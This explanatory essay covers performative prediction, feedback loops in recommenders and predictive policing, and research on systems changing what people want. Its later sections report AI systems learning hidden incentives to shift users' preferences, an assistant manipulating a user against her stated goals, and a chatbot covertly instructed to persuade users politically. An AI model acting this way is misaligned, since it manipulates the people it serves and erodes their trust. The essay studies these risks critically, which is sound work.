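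A platform could therefore be very close to the best possible engagement but far from the best possible utility. A manager who looked only at engagement would see a difference of about a tenth of a per cent, slightly in favour of the worse policy. However, the size of the gain depends heavily on how the model represents tastes. If a fraction p of users like niche items, they value them at (1 − p)/p. When one user in a hundred likes them, that user values them at 99, compared with 1 for a popular item. Nearly all the extra utility goes to these few people, and everyone else does slightly worse while the platform experiments. In simulations with a smoother spread of tastes, Besbes and colleagues found that engagement and utility favoured different policies only when strong niche tastes were rare enough. The model is better evidence that a platform can lose a lot of utility while engagement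 stays high than that 53 per cent is a typical figure.

How reliable a proxy is depends partly on whether its errors are random. Random errors in measuring illness would have denied some patients a place by bad luck, but they would not have pushed one racial group down the list year after year. Reliability also depends on how far the system can exploit the proxy's errors. Someone who uses a rough score to choose between two candidates can't go far wrong because of it, but a system that searches millions of options for the highest score will find the cases where the score is most mistaken, if there are any. A proxy is also safer if raising it doesn't use up something nobody measures, or if people are watching and can change the target in time.

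These conditions concern the relation between the proxy and the goal, so checking them requires evidence about the goal beyond the proxy itself. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the disparity only because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as insurance claims, and the software would have looked fair from the claims alone. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) borrows a procedure from measurement theory, the study of how to measure things like intelligence that nobody can observe directly. The designers first say what they mean by value. They then treat it as a hidden quantity that several observed signals reflect imperfectly, and check whether the resulting estimates behave as value should. The team tried this on Twitter with data from millions of users.

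## When deployment changes the data

Standard machine learning theory assumes that the process that generates the data stays the same whatever the model predicts. If so, a model that does well on held-out data should also do well in use. The assumption is reasonable for recognising insects in photographs, but it fails when people act on a prediction and so change what happens.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on this problem, starts with the example of recommendations. If a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it and so helps make the prediction true. Traffic forecasts can instead make themselves false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of crowds driving home from a concert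 after an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation app finds a country road that looks faster and sends everyone down it, and the country road jams.

Researchers call such predictions performative. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologise" is itself the act of apologising. Some cases overlap with Goodhart's law, as when borrowers adjust their finances to get a better score from a credit model. But Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a prediction can be performative without anyone trying to manipulate it, as with the drivers leaving the concert, who only want to get home.

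The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast ŷ of a candidate's share of the vote, and voters' reactions produce the result R(ŷ). If R is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result, there must be at least one forecast for which ŷ = R(ŷ). On a graph, an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the result. A pollster who publishes that number will be right, even though another number would have produced another result. A forecast's accuracy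 is therefore no evidence that it had no influence.

### Stable models and optimal models

The paper that brought this idea into machine learning, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, replaces the fixed data with a function. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss on data from a distribution D. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes this as small as possible for one fixed D. The performative risk is the loss a model incurs on the data it brings about:

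PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Because θ now appears twice, a model can be "best" in two ways. A model is performatively stable if, on the data its own deployment produces, no other model would do better, so retraining on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each candidate is judged on the data its own deployment would produce.

An invented example shows that the two can differ. A video app predicts a chance θ that a viewer will watch a particular video. The app displays the video more prominently when θ is higher, which makes the viewer more likely to watch it. The true chance of watching is 0.3 + 0.5θ. The loss is the squared difference between θ and the outcome, which is 1 if the viewer watches and 0 otherwise.

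The app starts with θ = 0. 30 per cent of viewers watch anyway, so the app retrains to 0.3. The higher prediction gives the video a better place, 45 per cent watch, and the app retrains to 0.45, then to 0.525, and onwards towards 0.6. At 0.6, retraining no longer changes the prediction, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

| Prediction θ | Share who watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
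| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 (stable) | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 1 (optimal) | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When the model predicts that 60 per cent of viewers will watch, 60 per cent do. Its error is still 0.24, because each viewer either watches or doesn't, and an average can't predict which. When the model predicts 1, the app promotes the video as hard as it can, and 80 per cent watch. The prediction is 20 points too high, yet the error is only 0.20, because the promotion makes viewers more alike and so easier to predict. The unpredictable part of the error falls from 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the overstatement adds only 0.2² = 0.04.

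An app that only retrains will settle at 0.6, where its data will contain no evidence against that value. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. The records at 0.6 also don't show that the app has doubled the video's audience.

Perdomo and colleagues use a similar example, a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. If μ is the strength of the real pattern and ε the strength of the prediction's influence, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With no influence, both equal μ. With μ and ε both at 0.2, θ is 0.25 for the stable model and 0.33 for the optimal one, so the optimal model again exaggerates. In both examples, exaggerating reduces prediction error because the predictions are self-fulfilling.

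### When retraining settles down

In the video app, each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable point, from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way under a condition on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. They measure the movement by the "earth mover's distance", the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into another, as if it were a pile of soil. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. The strong convexity, γ, is the least rate at which that slope steepens as the model moves away from its best value. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

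ε < γ/β

and after k rounds the distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the distance at the start.

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. The data they produce differ by at most ε times the distance between the models, so the slope of the average loss at any one point differs by at most εβ times that distance. Retraining on φ's data produces the model that minimises the average loss on those data, where the slope is zero. On θ's data, the slope at that same model is therefore at most εβ times the distance between θ and φ. Since the slope steepens by at least γ per unit of distance, the model retrained on θ's data can't be further away than εβ/γ times the original distance. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining always brings the two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining leads them to the same point.

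For the app, the slope of the squared error is 2(θ − y), where y is the outcome, so β and γ are both 2. The watch rate moves by half a point for each point of θ, so ε is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.5, which matches the halving. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the same condition is enough for convergence when a method adjusts the model slightly after each batch of data or each example. If any one of the three assumptions does not hold, retraining can fail to converge.

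### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk in a way that separates two routes to a good score. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is how well the new model fits today's data, and improving it is what people usually mean by learning. The bracket is the change in loss from moving the data, and lowering the loss this way is steering.

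Suppose the video app uses φ = 0.6 and could switch to θ = 1. On today's data, where 60 per cent watch, a prediction of 1 has an error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the current prediction. Deploying it raises the watch rate to 0.8 and cuts its error to 0.20. The bracket is therefore −0.20, and the new model's advantage over the current one comes entirely from steering.

A developer who tests candidate models on stored records would reject this one, while a developer who tests them on live users would adopt it. Keeping whichever model scores best after deployment is enough to select one that influences viewers, even if nobody intends that influence or knows about it.

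Steering isn't always bad, and prediction error is a poor guide to whether it is. Some American schools use a model to find students who are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the schools want to influence the outcome. If the help works, some students predicted to drop out will graduate, and the model will look less accurate than if the school had done nothing. The video app has a better score at θ = 1, but its formulation doesn't include whether the extra viewers enjoyed the video.

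### Three kinds of feedback

The distribution map shows that deployment changes the data, but not how. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, which require different amounts of foresight from a designer.

| Kind | What happens | Thermostat | Video app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control feedback | The system reacts to what it observes, under a fixed rule | It turns the furnace on when the room gets cold | It picks the next video after a viewer skips one |
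| Behavioural feedback | The system revises its rule in the light of results | It learns to turn the furnace on sooner, to keep the temperature steadier | It learns which choices lead to more watching |
| Exo-feedback | The setting itself shifts in response to the system | Households come to expect a different level of comfort, and a town's demand for electricity changes | Creators turn to outrage and conspiracy to win recommendations |

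An ordinary thermostat has only control feedback, and engineers understand such systems well. Behavioural feedback makes it harder to say who is responsible for what the system does, because the designers write the learning procedure but users supply the data. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is to blame if someone watches some violent extremist videos and the app learns to recommend nothing else.

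Exo-feedback is feedback that a problem formulation omits, and retraining doesn't remove it. If creators make more outrage videos because the app promotes them, the retrained model learns from data that contains more of them. Those videos may hold viewers better than whatever else is left, so the model promotes them again and gives creators a further reason to make them. This can happen even if the model's predictions are accurate throughout.

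Designers can build some of this into the formulation. Gilbert and colleagues mention research that lengthened a recommender's horizon so that it would account for whether creators stay on the platform. A longer horizon requires more monitoring, and it also gives the system another way to raise its reward, by influencing creators.

### The predictive policing loop

In the 2010s, researchers worried about a feedback loop in software that told police where to patrol. The most popular product, PredPol, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, so that each crime raised the forecast for its area and the effect faded with time. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates the incidents that residents report from those that officers discover on patrol. Officers can discover incidents only in the areas they patrol, which the software selects.

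Their simplest model has one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mix of colours in the urn represents the system's estimate of where crime happens.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols going to each settles at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the system can keep sending more patrols to one area even though the two are alike. If the rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the share going to B approaches 100 per cent. Patrols find slightly more crime per visit in B, and each crime they find sends more patrols there, so B's share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to send patrols in proportion to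 crime, which would give B about 52 per cent.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" tested its urn model of patrol allocation on data from Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation of PredPol. Police had recorded 609 drug incidents in the district with the most and 379 in the next. Estimates of drug use, based on health surveys, suggested that the first district should get 56.7 per cent of the patrols split between the two. The model eventually sent all the patrols to the first district.

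Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. With crime rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, and reported and discovered incidents counting equally, the paper's formula gives B about 53.6 per cent of patrols. The correct share is 52.4 per cent, and the runaway result is 100. That runaway result applies to offences that police mostly uncover for themselves. The 53.6 per cent figure assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't.

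One remedy is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover. If officers spend 90 per cent of their time in area A and the rest in area B, they will find nine times as many crimes in A even when the areas are identical. Dropping 90 per cent of the discoveries from A and 10 per cent of those from B makes the counts equal. In simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol close to the right split between areas, though PredPol's forecasts stayed noisy. The remedy doesn't require access to the software's internals, but it may fail if discoveries and reports don't track true crime rates.

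The model also leaves out deterrence, which the company gave as a reason to follow its forecasts. If a patrol car scares off burglars, the officer finds nothing, and the records then steer patrols away from a place where they were preventing burglaries. The loop would be self-defeating, as in the traffic example. A simulation can't establish which effect is stronger in practice.

Field evidence is scarce. In 2021, journalists found that forecasts by PredPol (renamed Geolitica that year) fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 American cities. A runaway loop would produce that pattern, but so would skewed crime records alone. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) describes a later attempt to test the forecasts. Of the 38 police departments, only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a day's data on where officers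 had gone. Fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts there matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. The department said that it had never used the software to direct patrols. If so, the loop could not have operated in Plainfield, and the results show only that the forecasts were poor.

By then Geolitica was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had bought none of Geolitica's crime prediction code. But according to Jaspreet Momi, SoundThinking still sells software that predicts crime by location.

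### Responses that jump

The convergence theorem requires people to respond weakly and smoothly to a model, and they often don't. A school that helps every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff will treat nearly identical students on either side of it quite differently. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call these restrictions "patently false in practice", although Perdomo was lead author of the paper that introduced them.

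An example from that original paper, applied here to the concert traffic, shows how retraining can fail. Let θ be the app's predicted chance that the country road is clear. If θ is above 0.5, everyone takes the road and it jams. If θ is 0.5 or lower, nobody takes it and it stays clear. When the app predicts 1, the road jams, and retraining changes the prediction to 0. The road then stays clear, retraining changes the prediction back to 1, and the cycle repeats for ever. The squared error is 1 every time, the worst possible. No stable model exists, because retraining on the outcome of any prediction produces a different prediction.

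The theory's other restriction is that the distribution map depends only on the current model. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first. But a driver who has sat in three jams on the country road may stop trusting the app, and a viewer whose tastes have shifted after a month of promoted videos won't respond as a new viewer would.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a designer can do without both restrictions by choosing at random among several models. It calls a mixture of models stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. For the country road, the app could predict 0.50 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The road would then be clear on half the days, and the average loss would be about 0.255. No fixed prediction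 could have an average loss below 0.25 on the same days, so the mixture is within about 0.005 of being stable.

Common training methods can find such mixtures. The regret of a sequence of models is their total loss minus the total loss the best single model would have had on the same data. If a method has regret Regret(T) after T deployments, choosing uniformly at random among its T models gives a mixture that is stable to within Regret(T)/T. This holds however people respond, even when they respond to the whole history of models or to several companies' models at once. The bound is useful for methods whose average regret, Regret(T)/T, shrinks towards zero.

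One such method for the country road is to retrain the app on all the data so far, not only the latest. Starting from 1, the app then predicts 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.57, and the swings around 0.5 shrink. If the app trained on only the latest data, its predictions would oscillate permanently.

Randomising also avoids a computational barrier. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that when εβ/γ is well above 1, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard even if one exists. Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient method can solve every such problem.

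A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year, so a practical method should need few deployments. Farina and Perdomo devised a procedure that needs roughly d × log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and δ is the permitted departure from stability. Earlier methods needed a number that grew as a power of 1/δ. When the earlier conditions hold and εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

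The guarantee for the procedure with few deployments holds only if the loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley, and the losses of large neural networks aren't convex. The number of deployments it needs also grows with d, so a platform that deploys a few dozen models a year could use it only for very small models. Most importantly for the gap, stability is a property of the loss. On the country road, the stable mixture still sends everyone into a jam on half of all days.

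### Finding out how people respond

The optimal model is harder to find than a stable one. A developer can check that a model is stable using only the data that results from deploying it, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would produce. The developer could run the whole search in simulation if the distribution map were known well enough, but it usually isn't.

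Ordinary operation may never reveal the map. When the video app has settled at 0.6, its records show a prediction of 0.6 and a watch rate of 60 per cent. These records fit the true rule, 0.3 + 0.5θ, but they would look the same if 60 per cent of people watched the video wherever it appeared. Only trying a different prediction can distinguish the two cases. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the problem more generally. If a person's characteristics fully determine a model's prediction, and the prediction varies smoothly with them, the records may not show whether the characteristics or the prediction caused the outcome. They recommend recording predictions and, where possible, varying some of them at random.

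Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a test that divides cases into groups, gives each group an arbitrary prediction, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If cases of a certain kind become more common whenever they receive a certain prediction, the predictions are probably the cause. They knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected such an effect, so they tried the test on artificial data and on real data to which they had added the effect. The test raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs. It also requires giving some people arbitrary predictions, which would be hard to defend in lending or medicine.

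One can also measure the influence directly. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the most it could change people's data, on average, through any action on a given list:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of people and F is the list of actions, such as possible changes to a ranking. z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm took action f, and dist measures the difference between the two. E is an average over chance, and "sup" means, in effect, the largest value. If the video app's θ is now 0.6 and it may choose any value from 0 to 1, it could cut the chance of watching by 0.3 or raise it by 0.2. Its power over watching is the larger of the two, 0.3.

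If a firm already fits its model to current data as well as possible, steering can reduce its loss further by at most a constant times its performative power, P. A firm with no performative power can only learn, much as a small farm has to accept the market price of wheat, but a firm with a lot of power may gain by changing what people do. In a simple economic model, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopolist has the most power, that personalised predictions increase it, and that two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none.

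*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports one of the few measurements made outside a simulation. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly chose, for each search, whether to rearrange the results before displaying them. It recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 per cent, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the page also contained advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss was 66 per cent. The effect of position seemed larger on Bing, but the volunteers used it too rarely for a precise estimate.

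The experiment is relevant to competition law. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping comparison sites and giving its own service a prominent box, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner sketch how an investigator might use the experiment's figures. Suppose that 80 per cent of a rival's traffic from search engines comes through Google, that 70 per cent of that Google traffic arrives when the rival is in one of the top two places, and that the average effect of a demotion is four-fifths of the 66 per cent measured for first place. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 per cent, of the rival's traffic from search engines. The first three numbers are assumptions, but an investigator could replace them with data.

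Even this experiment measured only what people clicked during a single search. It did not examine what happens when a search engine trains on those clicks, or whether people who see results in a different order for months start looking for different things.

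## When a system can change what people want

Recommender systems learn what people want mostly by watching what they do. This assumes that people want what they choose, an assumption economists call revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

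Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and it decides whether to open the app in the first place. Three numbers describe the content. The average value of an item to system 2, while it is still interested, is v. After each item there is a chance q that system 2 wants more. There is also a chance p that the item hooks system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". Each item also costs the user W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing. On average:

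items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that system 2 wants. The second covers the part after system 2 has had enough, when system 1 keeps scrolling. If the benefit would be negative, system 2 never opens the app. With invented values of v = 2 and W = 1, four versions of the content compare like this:

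| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will put up with | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Sessions of ten items can mean that the user's benefit has doubled or that it has vanished, and a platform that measures only session length can't tell which. In this model, the platform aims only to benefit its users, not to earn advertising revenue, but it harms them because it treats longer sessions as a sign of benefit. If it keeps making the content more moreish, engagement rises steadily until the user abruptly quits.

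Moreish content isn't always bad, since what hooks system 1 may also please system 2. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The benefit then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, when sessions last six items. Engagement peaks at between 13 and 14 items, where the benefit is zero again. A platform that checked its users' welfare early on would have found engagement a good proxy for it. The effect of features such as autoplay also depends on the content. Autoplay starts the next item without asking, which is fine when the content isn't very moreish.

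Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their model to data, and they assume that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones. More data of the same type would not solve the platform's problem. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views, especially in large volumes, mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the decision to open the app is more informative because system 2 makes it. A platform can also ask people what they value.

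### Whose preferences should count

The users in this model are inconsistent, but their preferences never change. Suppose instead that content can change their preferences. Content A yields 5 units of engagement every week. Content B yields 3 in the first week but changes the user's taste, so it yields 8 every week after that. A system with a one-week horizon picks A, by 5 to 3. A system with a horizon of two weeks or more picks B, because B leads by 11 to 10 after two weeks and its lead grows by 3 every week after that.

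Whether B was the better choice depends on which preferences we use to judge it. Suppose, generously, that engagement measures how much the user values the content.

| Preferences used to judge all three weeks | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The user's taste at the start | 15 | 9 |
| The user's taste in each week | 15 | 19 |
| The user's taste at the end | 15 | 24 |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In standard reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores every step. In their version, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change, so the same person may score the same action differently at different times. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, an ambiguity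 that even perfect knowledge of the person would not resolve.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob as he is now would score the first exposure at −100, but once he believed, he would score each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up the scores Bob gives at each step would break even at the second step and come out ahead from the third, so its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him.

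Judging the outcome by the person's final preferences gives a system even more freedom. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If the assistant maximises her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may work better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice would then end up eating fast food and feeling happy about it, which would have horrified her at the start.

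Using a person's initial preferences as the standard can also lead to bad results, though it might seem safer. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would pull him back whenever he began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to become one, then keeps encouraging him to continue even though he hates the life.

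Another standard is whether the user would endorse the change on reflection. They might if B is opera but not if it is gambling videos, though the engagement figures could be the same for both. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, whose story they can retell so that the influence seems welcome without changing the mathematics. It may also help to ask how the change came about. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction works better for conversations than for feeds, which may change someone's taste by repetition, without giving reasons or deceiving them.

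Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewards influence that the person might reasonably object to or makes the system too cautious to be much use. One objective uses the preferences the person would have developed without the system, so it doesn't reward helping them develop better ones. Another, which the paper introduces, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition. The examples are toy problems, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also observe that people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

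*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests capping how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in any single step, compared with how those preferences would have developed under some baseline. The per-step cap could stop B from transforming a user's taste in a week, while allowing the same change over a year. Such caps also restrict influence that people would welcome, such as a music course that teaches someone to enjoy jazz. Someone must also choose the baseline, and the paper acknowledges that the right choice depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

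### How training can uncover an incentive

A system may never learn to change people, even if doing so would raise its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the training method would not lead a system to act on it, however long training lasted. They worried that a small change of method could reveal such an incentive even if the objective stayed the same.

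Researchers tested this with a simple game. In each round a program chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends partly on its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the program to value only the current round, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. They then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When the population was large, the programs often learned to cooperate. Cooperating raised a learner's reward in the next round, so a learner that happened to cooperate was more likely to score well at the next comparison and be copied. Q-learning, another common method, produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs without this copying.

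Cooperating is harmless in this game, but it represents giving up some reward now to change the surroundings for later. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where showing readers a topic raises their interest in it and readers who dislike the top story visit less often. They scored the recommender on how accurately it predicted clicks. Population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner, but also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ordinary ones. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

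The researchers built these reactions into the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how real readers behave. It does show that the choice of training method can affect how much a system changes its users. A company that runs several versions of its recommender and keeps whichever did best last month does something similar to population-based training. Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site.

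Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022) proposed predicting how a recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it. They used simulated users, each with tastes represented by a point on a circle. These tastes tend to drift towards ones the feed is likely to satisfy. Users in some parts of the circle choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage, so a recommender that optimises for long-term engagement gains by moving users there. The researchers judged the content that users chose by three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under a random feed.

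| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement by showing people content that had slightly negative value by their original tastes. The penalty lowered a recommender's score when its content would not have suited users' original tastes or the tastes they would have developed under a random feed. It greatly improved both measures, which is unsurprising because they were part of the new objective. It also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss few companies would accept willingly.

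A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so the team also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 recorded histories of what the simulated users saw and chose. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overrated a long-horizon recommender without the penalty, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An analyst who relied on the model would have picked the better recommender but underestimated the other's harm.

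A recommender can change users' tastes even when its formulation leaves that influence out. The short-horizon recommender moved tastes in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though not as far. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses algorithms that assume each user's tastes are fixed, and treats the changes those algorithms cause as side effects.

It is also hard to detect on a live platform, because what someone watches can change permanently while their taste stays the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how. For example, if a system underestimates a user's interest in cookery, it rarely shows them cookery videos and so gets little evidence of its mistake. A temporary campaign that promotes those videos provides the evidence, the system's estimate improves, and the user is shown and watches more cookery from then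 on.

### How far ahead a system should look

If a formulation goes wrong because it leaves out people's reactions, an obvious remedy is to include them, by representing more of the setting or lengthening the horizon. Clickbait is the best argument for this. Suppose content C yields 7 units of engagement in its first week, after which the disappointed user trusts the app less and yields only 2 a week. A system with a one-week horizon selects C over A, by 7 units to 5. With a three-week horizon, it selects A, by 15 to 11. Carroll and colleagues (2024) report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A designer may also find a longer horizon convenient because, as Gilbert and colleagues note, the system can learn more complicated behaviour without anyone specifying it.

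But the three-week horizon that makes the system reject C also makes it choose B. The 2024 paper describes three effects of lengthening the horizon. The system can carry out influence that takes many steps, influence that lowers reward at first has time to raise it later, and delayed losses of reward begin to count. The paper also proves a theorem for a simple case in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. If the system's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a long enough horizon always favours making the change. B meets this condition, since 8 is more than 5.

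As with the video app's regretful viewer, a longer horizon captures harm only if the harm reduces later engagement, as it does for C. When B changes a user's taste, the user watches more. If that change is bad for them, the harm won't appear in the engagement figures, however long the horizon. Adding this harm to the objective would help, but someone would first have to decide which preferences define it.

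Gilbert and colleagues' self-driving car brakes too sharply on a short time horizon, which makes other drivers react defensively, and crawls on a long one, which may provoke road rage or cause accidents. Driving combines instant reactions, manoeuvres such as merging, and route planning, and the right horizon depends on which of these the car is learning. If the designers added the other drivers to the model, the car could learn to avoid alarming them, but it could also learn that edging forward makes them give way.

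Gilbert and colleagues also warn that a longer horizon requires information to flow between people and organisations that used to keep it separate, and that the norms for these flows are often unwritten. A designer may break one without knowing it exists.

Evidence from working systems doesn't yet settle how much long-horizon recommenders steer people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) examines a paper on a live video recommender that used reinforcement learning. One technical correction nearly tripled the nominations of videos that had not historically ranked at the top, and another raised watch time by 0.85 per cent. The work assumed that today's recommendation affects what the user does tomorrow, but the paper did not isolate how much of the gain came from this effect.

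### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Simulated users change their minds as their programmers decide, but real people may resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences. The best recent test of how easily a system can change real people's minds is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot service resembling ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three American states. After participants had used it for four weeks for ordinary tasks, such as planning trips, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

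For the next eight weeks, one group used a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this only in passing, when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

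| Result | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is small. The one-point estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could easily be zero. The shift of 0.034 standard deviations, based on three questions, was only just statistically significant.

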